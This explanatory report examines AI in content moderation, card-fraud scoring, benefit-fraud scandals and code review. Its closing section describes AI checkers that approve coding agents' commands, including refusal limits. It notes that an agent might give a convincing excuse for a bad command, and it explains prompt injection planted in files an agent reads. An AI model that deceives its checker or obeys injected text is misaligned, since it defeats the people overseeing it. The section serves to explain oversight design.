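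In November, Meta employees gave the Guardian a much bleaker account, which Harrison Dupré (2026) relays in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. Employees trying to resolve a problem sometimes found that the team responsible no longer existed. One said it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew somebody at Meta.

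Meta replied that its rules apply equally to everyone, that users can appeal, and that its "latest tests" showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. It gave the same two figures in June, so the results may not have been new.

### Can all of these claims be true?

The March and November figures can both be true, but they give very different impressions of how much better the AI is. March's headline result came from one category, which Meta had good reason to choose because the AI did well in it, while the November figures are averages.

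Suppose human reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly, for a precision of 90%. Meta reported roughly similar precision for its removals in late 2025, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. An AI that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer mistakes would make 99 correct removals and 8.7 wrong ones, raising precision to about 92%. If the AI instead cut the rate of mistakes by 60%, as in the March result, precision would reach 96%.

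The AI can also do worse in some categories while the average improves. In Facebook's EU figures, adult sexual solicitation accounted for about 3% of the removals that people took part in. If detections there doubled, and Meta's average weights each category by its size, the other categories would need to gain only 7% on average to produce the overall 10%, and some of them could have got worse.

The employees could also be right. A system can make fewer mistakes overall and still make more in Turkish or Portuguese, or on political posts. Its mistakes can also do more harm if users have more trouble getting them corrected.

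To verify Meta's figures, an outsider would need a random sample of posts that both the AI and ordinary reviewers had judged. Experts would then grade the decisions without knowing which were the AI's, though even experts often disagree about such posts. Meta would have to publish the sample size and separate figures for wrongful removals and missed violations in each category and language.

A study of Meta's AI moderation would also have to identify the model tested, because results for one model wouldn't necessarily hold for another. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

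Checking the employees' account would require different data, such as how often users appealed before and after March, how often they won, and how long they waited, again broken down by language. The closest available data is a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the previous rate, but the group can count only the cases it hears about, and it may have heard about more of them because it became better known.

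Prevalence should fall if the new systems are catching more, but it is not a neutral test because Meta is also starting to use AI to measure it. Even a change in how people label the samples can move the figure. Estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to better training and procedures for the reviewers. If the measuring method changes at the same time as the moderation system, outsiders can learn very little from a before-and-after comparison.

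### A report that nobody read

The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to rule on difficult moderation decisions, has been cautiously positive about the change. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote that LLMs could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that mistakes could be disastrous in a fast-moving crisis. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

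The Oversight Board may be better placed than anyone else outside Meta to check the company's claims. It had early access to the LLM system by October, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). But that access is confidential, so how much the public learns will depend on what the Board can include in the guidance it is preparing.

In September 2026 the Oversight Board decided a case in which Meta had left a reported post up without anyone reviewing it. A Facebook user had posted a realistic AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. Two people, including the councillor, reported it, but Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review, so it stayed up. Both appealed, and still nobody looked at it. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration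 Views* reports that Meta assessed the video only after the Board raised the case.

The failure happened in the queue. Ranking a report low can amount to deciding to leave the post up, and this mistake is hard to notice because no reviewer records a verdict that could later be found wrong. Software could in principle have given more weight to who was reporting, since people are bad at spotting deepfakes by eye but the councillor knew that the video was fake.

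However, human review might not have changed the outcome. When Meta did assess the video, it concluded that the post broke no rule and didn't need an AI label. A majority of the Board disagreed and ordered the post removed as hate speech against refugees. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. An LLM trained on Meta's past decisions might well have reached the same conclusion as Meta.

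The post dates from November 2025, before the March announcement, so it isn't evidence against the new systems. In a similar case from September 2025, Meta's software flagged a sexualised video of a woman, reportedly made with AI, as potentially harmful and likely to spread. The Oversight Board found that neither that flag nor two user reports and an appeal led to a human review.

The Oversight Board has asked Meta to prioritise AI-generated content when users report it (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). That would help in cases like these, but other reports will wait longer unless Meta adds reviewers. LLMs might help more here than anywhere else, because they could at least read every report.

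### TikTok and the error rates reported in the EU

TikTok has gone further than Meta, at least by the numbers it reports. According to Drecksler, it had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024. Nearly all of its EU removals in that half-year were automatic. In July it announced plans to cut another 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety.

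The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of their decisions were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today.

TikTok automatically removed about 98 million uploads in the EU in the following half-year. If the error rate was still 2.4%, more than 2 million of those removals were wrong, or about 13,000 a day.

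The real error rate may be higher than the EU figure. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million of them after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8% of removals, twice the EU error rate, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged or noticed. Both figures could be accurate, since they cover different places and the worldwide one includes removals by people, but the gap is large enough that TikTok ought to explain how it confirms that a decision was correct.

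Comparing platforms is riskier still. Facebook's automated share of 81% and TikTok's 94% come from different periods, and the gap may partly reflect what each company counts. The European Commission introduced standard reporting templates in July 2025 to fix such problems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports that used the templates against 630 million individual decisions that eight platforms had filed in a public database. All eight platforms had problems with their data, and some gave information in their reports that conflicted with their database records. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and half of its records arrived more than two weeks after the decision.

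The new templates also include accuracy, precision and recall for each language, which are needed to test the complaint that Meta's AI is weak outside English, because poor accuracy in a language with few decisions barely changes the overall figure. If a language made up 1% of TikTok's automated decisions and the AI was right only 80% of the time in it, that would have lowered TikTok's overall accuracy, which was 97.6%, by less than 0.2 percentage points.

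Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. These figures don't show how accurate the systems are. A better test would compare Facebook's results in a language such as Greek or Romanian before and after March 2026. Fluent readers would have to check the AI's decisions, and a platform loses those readers when it cuts its reviewers.

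## What happened when fraud detection was handed to AI?

Card companies began handing fraud checks to AI in the early 1990s. The change has gone fairly well, judging by Britain and France, where card fraud is a smaller share of spending than it was ten years ago. Governments that automated the search for benefit fraud and overpayments did much worse. Systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, two of which did little more than arithmetic, led to false accusations or unlawful demands for money against hundreds of thousands of people.

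### From a phone call to a score

Shop assistants once had to telephone for approval before accepting a credit card, according to *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* by Horan (2014) of the scoring company FICO. By the early 1990s criminals were making counterfeit cards that passed the physical checks. In September 1992 the company HNC introduced Falcon, which used a neural network, a model that learns patterns from past examples. Falcon compared each payment with the cardholder's usual purchases and recent fraud trends, then estimated the probability that the payment was fraudulent, according to a company announcement reposted on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993). American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported that, before the end of the decade, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers were using it.

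Analysts still followed up the payments that Falcon scored highest, and the software listed reasons for each score to help them, as FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes.

Today's systems use far more information, but the steps are much the same. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe how a model at the payments company Ant International handles a card payment:

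1. The system gathers the details of the payment and the earlier history of the user, the card and the device. It also looks up a summary of the user's links to other users, which it has worked out in advance to save time.
2. The model turns all this into a risk score, which takes about 47 milliseconds on average.
3. A separate program combines the score with the company's fixed rules and returns a decision. Ant sets the threshold by budget, so that the system intervenes in the riskiest 0.5% of payments.

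All of this has to finish within 250 milliseconds.

The usual choices are to approve the payment, decline it or ask the customer to confirm it, for example in a banking app. European law requires a check of this kind, called strong customer authentication, for many online payments, but lets banks skip it when the risk looks low. French banks seem to choose these exemptions well. OSMP, a payment-security body chaired by a deputy governor of the Banque de France, gives figures in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) for domestic online payments made through 3-D Secure, the standard system for such checks. The fraud rate was 0.03% for payments that skipped strong authentication and 0.06% for those that went through it. The second rate is higher because banks apply the check to riskier payments.

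The biggest change since Falcon is how the models learn. Older models needed examples labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, while the newest first train on huge numbers of unlabelled payments, much as an LLM learns by predicting the next word. Visa's TREASURE model learned from six billion card transactions by predicting the details of each cardholder's next one, according to *CADENCE* (2026). *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) reports that the model improved detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems.

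Learning from unlabelled payments is most useful where known frauds are scarce. At AlipayHK, Ant's Hong Kong business, Han and colleagues had only 732 risky payments to train on. A model trained first on payment histories, and then on just a tenth of the Hong Kong labels, caught 28% of risky payments by flagging the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest. The same model without the first round of training caught 10%, even with all the labels.

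### Late answers and missing ones

Labels are scarce partly because they arrive late. A chargeback can mark a payment as fraud only after someone notices the payment and disputes it. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) points out that a model trained on chargebacks therefore misses the most recent kinds of fraud.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long it took to block defrauded cards in a real system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, and most took up to a week or ten days. About two-thirds of the accounts had at least four more transactions on the same day. Customers can take much longer to file a formal dispute, since card networks typically give them about four months.

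Investigators can supply some answers sooner, but they have time to check only a small share of alerts, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains. The rest of the training data depends on customers, some of whom rarely read their statements.

If the bank declines a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent, because no money moves and nobody disputes anything. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective-labels problem in a 2017 paper about decisions such as bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have fled only if the judge lets the defendant go. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains why missing outcomes are worse than late ones. A delay unrelated to the model's decisions only makes the bank's estimate of the model's accuracy out of date,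 but the estimate is biased if those decisions determine which outcomes the bank sees.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. It declines 600 of the frauds along with 900 legitimate purchases, and the other 400 frauds later come back as chargebacks. Its recall is 60%, but the bank can't calculate this because its records show only 1,500 declined payments and 400 chargebacks. From those records, recall could be anywhere from zero, if every declined payment was legitimate, to 79%, if every one was fraudulent.

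Retraining can make this worse. If the bank trains the next model only on payments it approved, the training data includes the 400 frauds that got through but none of the 600 that the old model stopped. The next model could be worse at recognising the most obvious kinds of fraud.

The bank could find out more by approving a random 2% of the payments it would otherwise decline. That is 30 payments, of which about 12 would turn out to be fraudulent. The bank could then estimate that 40% of its declined payments are fraudulent, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. To narrow that range, it would have to approve more of these payments, knowingly letting more fraud through.

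Ant did something similar on a much larger scale. For eight weeks in the summer of 2026, Han and colleagues randomly divided part of the company's traffic between the new model and two older ones, and let all three score payments without intervening. Later outcomes showed which payments had been risky. If each model had flagged the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest, the new model would have caught 29.8% of the risky payments, compared with 16.5% and 7.4% for the older models. This is a fair way to compare models, but even the best one would have missed more than two-thirds of the risky payments at that threshold.

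The models then made real decisions for about ten weeks. The chargeback rate was 28% lower with the new model than with the weaker of the two older ones. But Ant counted only the losses recorded by October 25, eleven days after the last payments in the test, so many chargebacks had probably not arrived yet. Because Ant assigned payments to the models at random, the delay affects all of them and is unlikely to change which one did best, though it could easily change the 28% figure. Ant also ran the test on its own product.

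Asking the customer avoids much of the problem. A customer who replies "yes, that was me" to a text message lets a legitimate payment go through and labels it as genuine within seconds.

### What the official figures show

| Cards | Earlier fraud rate | Latest fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.074% (2015) | 0.047% (2025) |
| UK | 0.084% (2016) | 0.057% (2025) |
| US, debit only | 0.078% (2011) | 0.176% (2023) |

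These figures are shares of the value of payments. The French figures come from OSMP, with the 2015 rate calculated from its totals. The British figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, and the American ones are Federal Reserve data reported in Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025). The three countries measure fraud slightly differently, but the difference in direction is too large for definitions to explain.

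AI scoring can't be the main reason for that difference, because most of the largest American card issuers were already using Falcon in the 1990s. Other safeguards probably explain more of it. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), reported jointly with the European Central Bank that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication is not compulsory. Payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons too. Fraud is also much more common in American shops than in European ones. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed calculated that in 2023 fraud accounted for 0.142% of in-person debit payments on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, compared with 0.007% of in-person card payments in the European Economic Area.

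Even in Europe, the improvement isn't steady. Losses on cards issued there rose 29% in 2024, to €1.33 billion, according to the EBA.

The closest figure to a national detection rate comes from the UK. Banks reported preventing £1.33 billion of card fraud there in 2025 and losing £595 million, so they stopped about 69% of it by value, up from 61% in 2016. This estimate also has a selective-labels problem, because prevented fraud is largely payments that never happened. A bank that declined more legitimate purchases might report preventing more fraud.

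The number of successful card frauds in the UK also more than doubled over those nine years, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, while the average loss fell from £339 to £158. The checks have done more to limit how much criminals take from each card than to reduce the number of victims.

None of these official figures counts the legitimate payments that banks wrongly decline, so a bank could lower its fraud rate just by declining more payments. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraud, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. On 1.85 million payments from a large bank, the paper's model raised 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system. These figures are old, and newer models may well do better.

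The Ant test suggests that false alarms are still common, though. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, roughly the rate Stripe gives, Ant's system would intervene in 5,000 of every million payments and catch 298 frauds, a precision of 6%. About 4,700 honest customers would have a payment declined or have to prove who they were.

### When the customer makes the payment

Card checks mostly verify that the person paying is the real customer, so they are little use when a criminal has tricked that customer into paying. OSMP puts fraud by manipulation, such as calls from fake bank advisers, at €516 million in France in 2025. That was 42% of all payment fraud, up from 22% in 2021. In Belgium, bank transfers accounted for €307 million of the €369 million lost to fraud in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026).

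Asking customers to check a payment works badly in a scam, because they believe the scammer's story and confirm the payment. UK Finance reports that criminals also talk people into reading out the one-time passcodes their banks send them.

AI can make a scammer's story more convincing. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

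The employee checked by looking and listening, which the deepfakes were made to defeat. The banks' identity checks didn't help either, because a real employee with the authority to pay was making the transfers. A call to the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. A system that flagged a series of large payments to unfamiliar accounts might also have exposed it.

Having software check voices instead of people doesn't necessarily help. In 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, used an AI copy of his own voice to get past the voice check on Lloyds Bank's automated phone line. The system also asked for a date of birth, which a criminal could often find. Bank staff would have struggled too, judging by the 54% accuracy that Ivory and colleagues measured for voices.

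Synthetic identities, which are invented customers often built from a mixture of real and false details, cause a similar problem when someone opens an account. A clerk may find that the customer's face matches the passport photo perfectly, because the criminal made both. There may also be no real person to notice the account and complain, so the bank can mistake the eventual loss for an ordinary unpaid debt. The fraud model then trains on data that wrongly records the customer as genuine but unable to pay.

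Nobody seems to know how common these methods are. UK Finance's report discusses deepfakes and synthetic identities in a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, but the foreword doesn't count either. The report's statistics sort scams by the story the victim was told, so they can't show how often scammers used a cloned voice. Cloned voices should be especially useful for impersonating a chief executive, a police officer or a bank, but British losses from those scams fell in 2025. Losses to fake chief executives halved to £5.6 million, and those to fake police and bank staff fell 18% to £55.5 million. Voice cloning may be making individual scams more convincing, but it hasn't yet caused a surge in the British figures.

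### Michigan: accused by an average

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from past cases. MiDAS looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported, then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could automatically issue a finding of fraud, with a penalty of four times the money supposedly owed. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

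One of the rules spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives about $460 for every week of the quarter, so the person's truthful reports of earning nothing in the last seven weeks look like fraud.

According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in under two years, and a state review of some that the computer had decided alone found that it was wrong 93% of the time. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* puts the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more. It also describes records that point to a fault in importing data, which meant that the system often accused people without all the information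 it needed.

Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed half of these and overturned 47.5% of those it reviewed, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That is a terrible rate for findings of fraud. It is still much lower than 93%, although the cases given to staff may have been different from the start.

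Averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. The staff apparently applied the same bad rule as the computer, so their involvement couldn't correct it. A reversal didn't always prove that the claimant was innocent, because the agency dropped these cases unless an employer supplied weekly pay records, and employers often didn't.

People also had trouble defending themselves. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). The agency had stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months, but it was still reviewing old cases in 2017. In 2022, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement with victims. In a letter, the agency's director, Dale (2023), acknowledged the 93% error rate and described a $78 million replacement for the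 system.

### Australia: the same mistake on a larger scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averages. From 2016, it compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual income evenly into two-week periods and calculated a debt. This was another fixed rule, and it treated people with irregular work as though they had earned the same amount every two weeks.

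Officials had used averages before, but they normally looked into a mismatch themselves and could ask employers for records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The government said in early 2017 that about one in five people who received a letter owed nothing once they had explained the difference. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that an average alone could not establish a debt, so every debt based only on averaging was unlawful. Some people with these debts may have owed something, but nobody had shown how much.

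The government stopped relying on averages alone that month, more than three years after the scheme began. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014, before any letters went out.

### The Netherlands: a learned model and a merciless rule

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the only one of the three to involve a learned model. From 2013, the tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a model trained on past cases. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

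Dutch officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. They received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). They therefore had to look for something wrong without knowing what had raised suspicion. Two decades earlier, Falcon had given bank analysts reasons with its scores.

The model was only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency. Whatever first drew attention to a family, the authority applied the law so strictly that a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could mean repaying a full year's benefit. Many families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros.

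The Dutch case has no error rate comparable to Michigan's 93%. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, but that ruling concerned how the model worked, not how often it was wrong. The Dutch government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but the model may never have flagged many of them.

The mistakes took years to correct. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

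### Why did card fraud turn out better?

Accuracy doesn't obviously explain the difference between Michigan and the banks. If 93% of Michigan's automatic findings were wrong, their precision was 7%, compared with 17% in Visa's example and about 6% in the calculation for Ant's system. Banks can tolerate such low precision because a flag usually leads to a declined payment or a question, whereas in Michigan it led to a finding of fraud and a large penalty.

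A shopper whose card is declined finds out immediately and can confirm the payment or use another card. When fraud is missed, the loss is usually reversible too, since British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. Someone MiDAS accused might not find out until the state took their tax refund, and by then the deadline for an appeal had often passed. Much of the difference in harm is therefore explained by how quickly and easily mistakes could be reversed.

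It doesn't explain why the benefit systems made so many mistakes, or why they kept making them. Averaging wages was a bad rule from the start, and a good appeals process would have exposed that sooner without improving the rule. Card systems also get corrected by people who have every reason to complain, since a missed fraud produces a chargeback. In Michigan and Australia, the system could go ahead when a person didn't reply, whether they had no defence or had never seen the letter.

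Different people also bear the cost of a mistake. A bank that declines a good payment loses its fee and may lose the customer, while a benefits agency that wrongly demands repayment may collect the money. Australia's government had counted on Robodebt for budget savings, which gave it a reason not to check the debts closely.

How much victims of bank transfer fraud lose depends on the rules about who pays. Transfers are hard to reverse, and in the European Economic Area customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, according to the EBA. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many scam victims, and UK Finance reports that 88% of the losses covered by the rules were repaid in the first year. These figures cover missed frauds rather than false accusations, but they show that a victim of a mistake can lose little money even when the payment is hard to reverse.

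Michigan could have used the same flags to start inquiries. With a precision of 7%, the agency would have made about 14 inquiries for each fraud it confirmed. That would have taken a lot of staff time, particularly when employers were slow to send pay records, but card companies accept roughly the same ratio when they ask customers whether they made a payment.

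## What happened when AI began to review code and approve the actions of coding agents?

Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so they can often undo a bad change within minutes. That makes code one of the safer areas to let an AI do the checking, just as wrongly declining a card payment does little harm because the mistake is easy to reverse. But restoring the old code doesn't bring back a deleted database or make a leaked password secret again.

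Companies have automated both the review of finished code changes and the approval of individual commands before a coding agent runs them.

### More code than people can read

At Meta, changes per developer rose 51% and the average human-merged change grew 105.9%. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer in a year, although they may not cover exactly the same changes. Reviewers fell behind, and Adams and colleagues found thousands of changes waiting in some of Meta's large groups.

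Some of this code comes from RACER, a Meta tool in which an AI agent follows a runbook, or prepared instructions for one type of job. Typical jobs are deleting unused code and fixing broken tests. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions. Much of this work is tedious, especially to review, so it was an obvious place for Meta to start.

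### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR, Meta's automated review system, picks out code changes that can land without a person reading them first. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

1. **Authorship.** RADAR separates changes that people wrote from those that software wrote. Some software makes the same fixed edit throughout the code without using an LLM. Once people have approved that software, its changes can skip the risk score and the AI reviewer.
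2. **Eligibility.** A RACER runbook needs a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents (failures in a live service), few reverts and few rejections by people. Human authors need a suitable role and must belong to a team rota that handles urgent problems. Open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting rules always go to people.
3. **Risk score.** A model trained to predict incidents ranks the change against others. Trusted runbooks qualify if the change is among the safest half, and other AI sources only if it is among the safest fifth.
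4. **AI reviewer.** An LLM reads the code and sorts each part into safe types, such as added tests or comments, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and a single sign of risk rules the change out.
5. **Tests.** The change must also pass automated tests and other fixed checks.
6. **Landing.** AI-written changes land after a delay in which a person can still object. Human authors can land their change immediately and have a colleague read it later. If the change meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it at all.

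Groups within Meta can adjust these rules. One effectively ignores the risk score for machine-written changes and relies on the LLM.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing as many as 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues don't give the total number of changes at Meta, so it's unclear how much of the company's code now skips human review.

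### Are the changes safer because of RADAR?

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third of the rate for other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so both rates would be lower than those for other changes even if its AI reviewer did nothing.

A rough calculation shows that sorting changes by risk score can by itself produce a large difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose Meta makes 100,000 changes and 100 of them cause incidents. The 10,000 flagged changes would include 60 that cause incidents, a rate of 0.6%, and the other 90,000 would include 40, a rate of about 0.04%. The unflagged group's rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged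 group's. RADAR usually uses much stricter thresholds and also filters by track record and type of code, so selection alone could plausibly account for most of the one-fiftieth ratio.

Another problem is that the paper calculates both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. If people abandoned all of those, none could have been reverted or caused an incident. The revert rate for the RADAR-reviewed changes that landed would then be about half that of other changes, not a third. More likely, many of the 204,000 landed after a person reviewed them, in which case human reviewers deserve some of the credit for RADAR's record.

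A footnote in the paper may be better evidence than either ratio. Experts at Meta examined every incident by hand and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote's wording is awkward. This is the relevant comparison, because removing human review doesn't reduce safety if the reviewer would have missed the problem anyway. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and none out of five would be much weaker evidence than none out of 500. The experts were also judging with hindsight, on behalf of the company that built the system.

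Meta could get a much better answer by sending a random half of the changes that pass all of RADAR's tests to human reviewers anyway, then comparing the two halves. At 25,000 changes a day, a large sample wouldn't take long to collect.

The paper's evidence on loosening the risk threshold is even weaker. Adams and colleagues conclude that moving it from the 25th to the 50th percentile did not make the system less safe. But the revert and incident rates they give are averages over all 535,000 changes, from before and after the move, so they could fail to show a rise afterwards.

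They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may have meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter. If they meant 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70%. Either would be a large saving, but some of it presumably comes from giving RADAR the simplest changes. The time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by a more believable 35%.

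### OpenAI's code reviewer

RADAR's reviewer makes a yes-or-no decision about changes that already look safe. OpenAI's reviewer examines every change the company's engineers propose, comments on problems it finds, and leaves the decision to people. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This made reviews quick but hid many bugs. For example, if a programmer changes a timer to count in milliseconds instead of seconds, the edit may look correct on its own, but a file that nobody changed may still set the timer to "30", meaning 30 seconds. OpenAI's reviewer can find that file by searching the whole repository, which is the project's full collection of code. It can also run code to test whether a suspected bug is real.

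Trębacz and colleagues had people grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also see the repository and run code, it found more of the important problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review helped further. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, project owners can also direct what the reviewer looks for by writing instructions in a file, such as a rule to check that every page that should require a login does.

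Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer commented on 36% of the Codex-written changes.

OpenAI's formula weighs the value of a correct comment against checking time and false alarms. Suppose 46% of comments are correct, checking one takes two minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Comments are then worth making on average if a correct one saves more than about 16 minutes. At 53%, it needs to save only about 13. Most real bugs take up more time than that, so a reviewer can still be well worth having even if about half its comments are wrong.

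However, how often authors act on comments doesn't measure how often the comments are correct. An author may ignore a correct comment about something trivial, or accept a wrong one because Codex can make the suggested change with little effort. The lower rate for Codex-written code is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer might be wrong more often on that code, or people might care less about improving code they didn't write.

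None of these rates includes the bugs that the reviewer missed. Missed bugs are a particular concern because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it could overlook its own mistakes.

Trębacz and colleagues did run one test of how many bugs their reviewer missed, using bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a fraction of the computing effort needed to write the code. As they cut its effort, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. But an earlier AI reviewer had originally found all of these bugs, so the test couldn't reveal any that both reviewers would miss.

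### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewers have less chance to reconsider a command than a code change, because a command takes effect as soon as it runs. OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode both use an AI checker instead of the user, but the two checkers receive different information and check different actions.

| | Auto-review (OpenAI) | Auto mode (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a check | Actions inside the sandbox | Reading files, and editing files inside the project |
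| Goes to the AI checker | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Other actions, such as most shell commands and web requests |
| What the checker considers | The user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect | The user's messages and the agent's commands, judged against a written policy |
| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer route or asks the user | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route |
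| When it stops | After repeated refusals | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with 10,000 actions taken by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, users would have had to review the other 720. The checker approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

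The checker can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the checker does not change the sandbox's limits, and it has nothing to review if the user has told Codex never to ask for approval.

Anthropic lets its agent edit project files unchecked because users can inspect and undo the edits later. For actions that reach the checker, a vague request counts as limited permission. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches that colleagues share. Auto mode also suspends the very broad permission rules that many users have written, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the checker.

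Anthropic's design hides the agent's own explanations from the checker, because the agent might produce a convincing excuse for a bad command to get a job finished. It also hides the files and web pages the agent has read, because these could contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an AI follow an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

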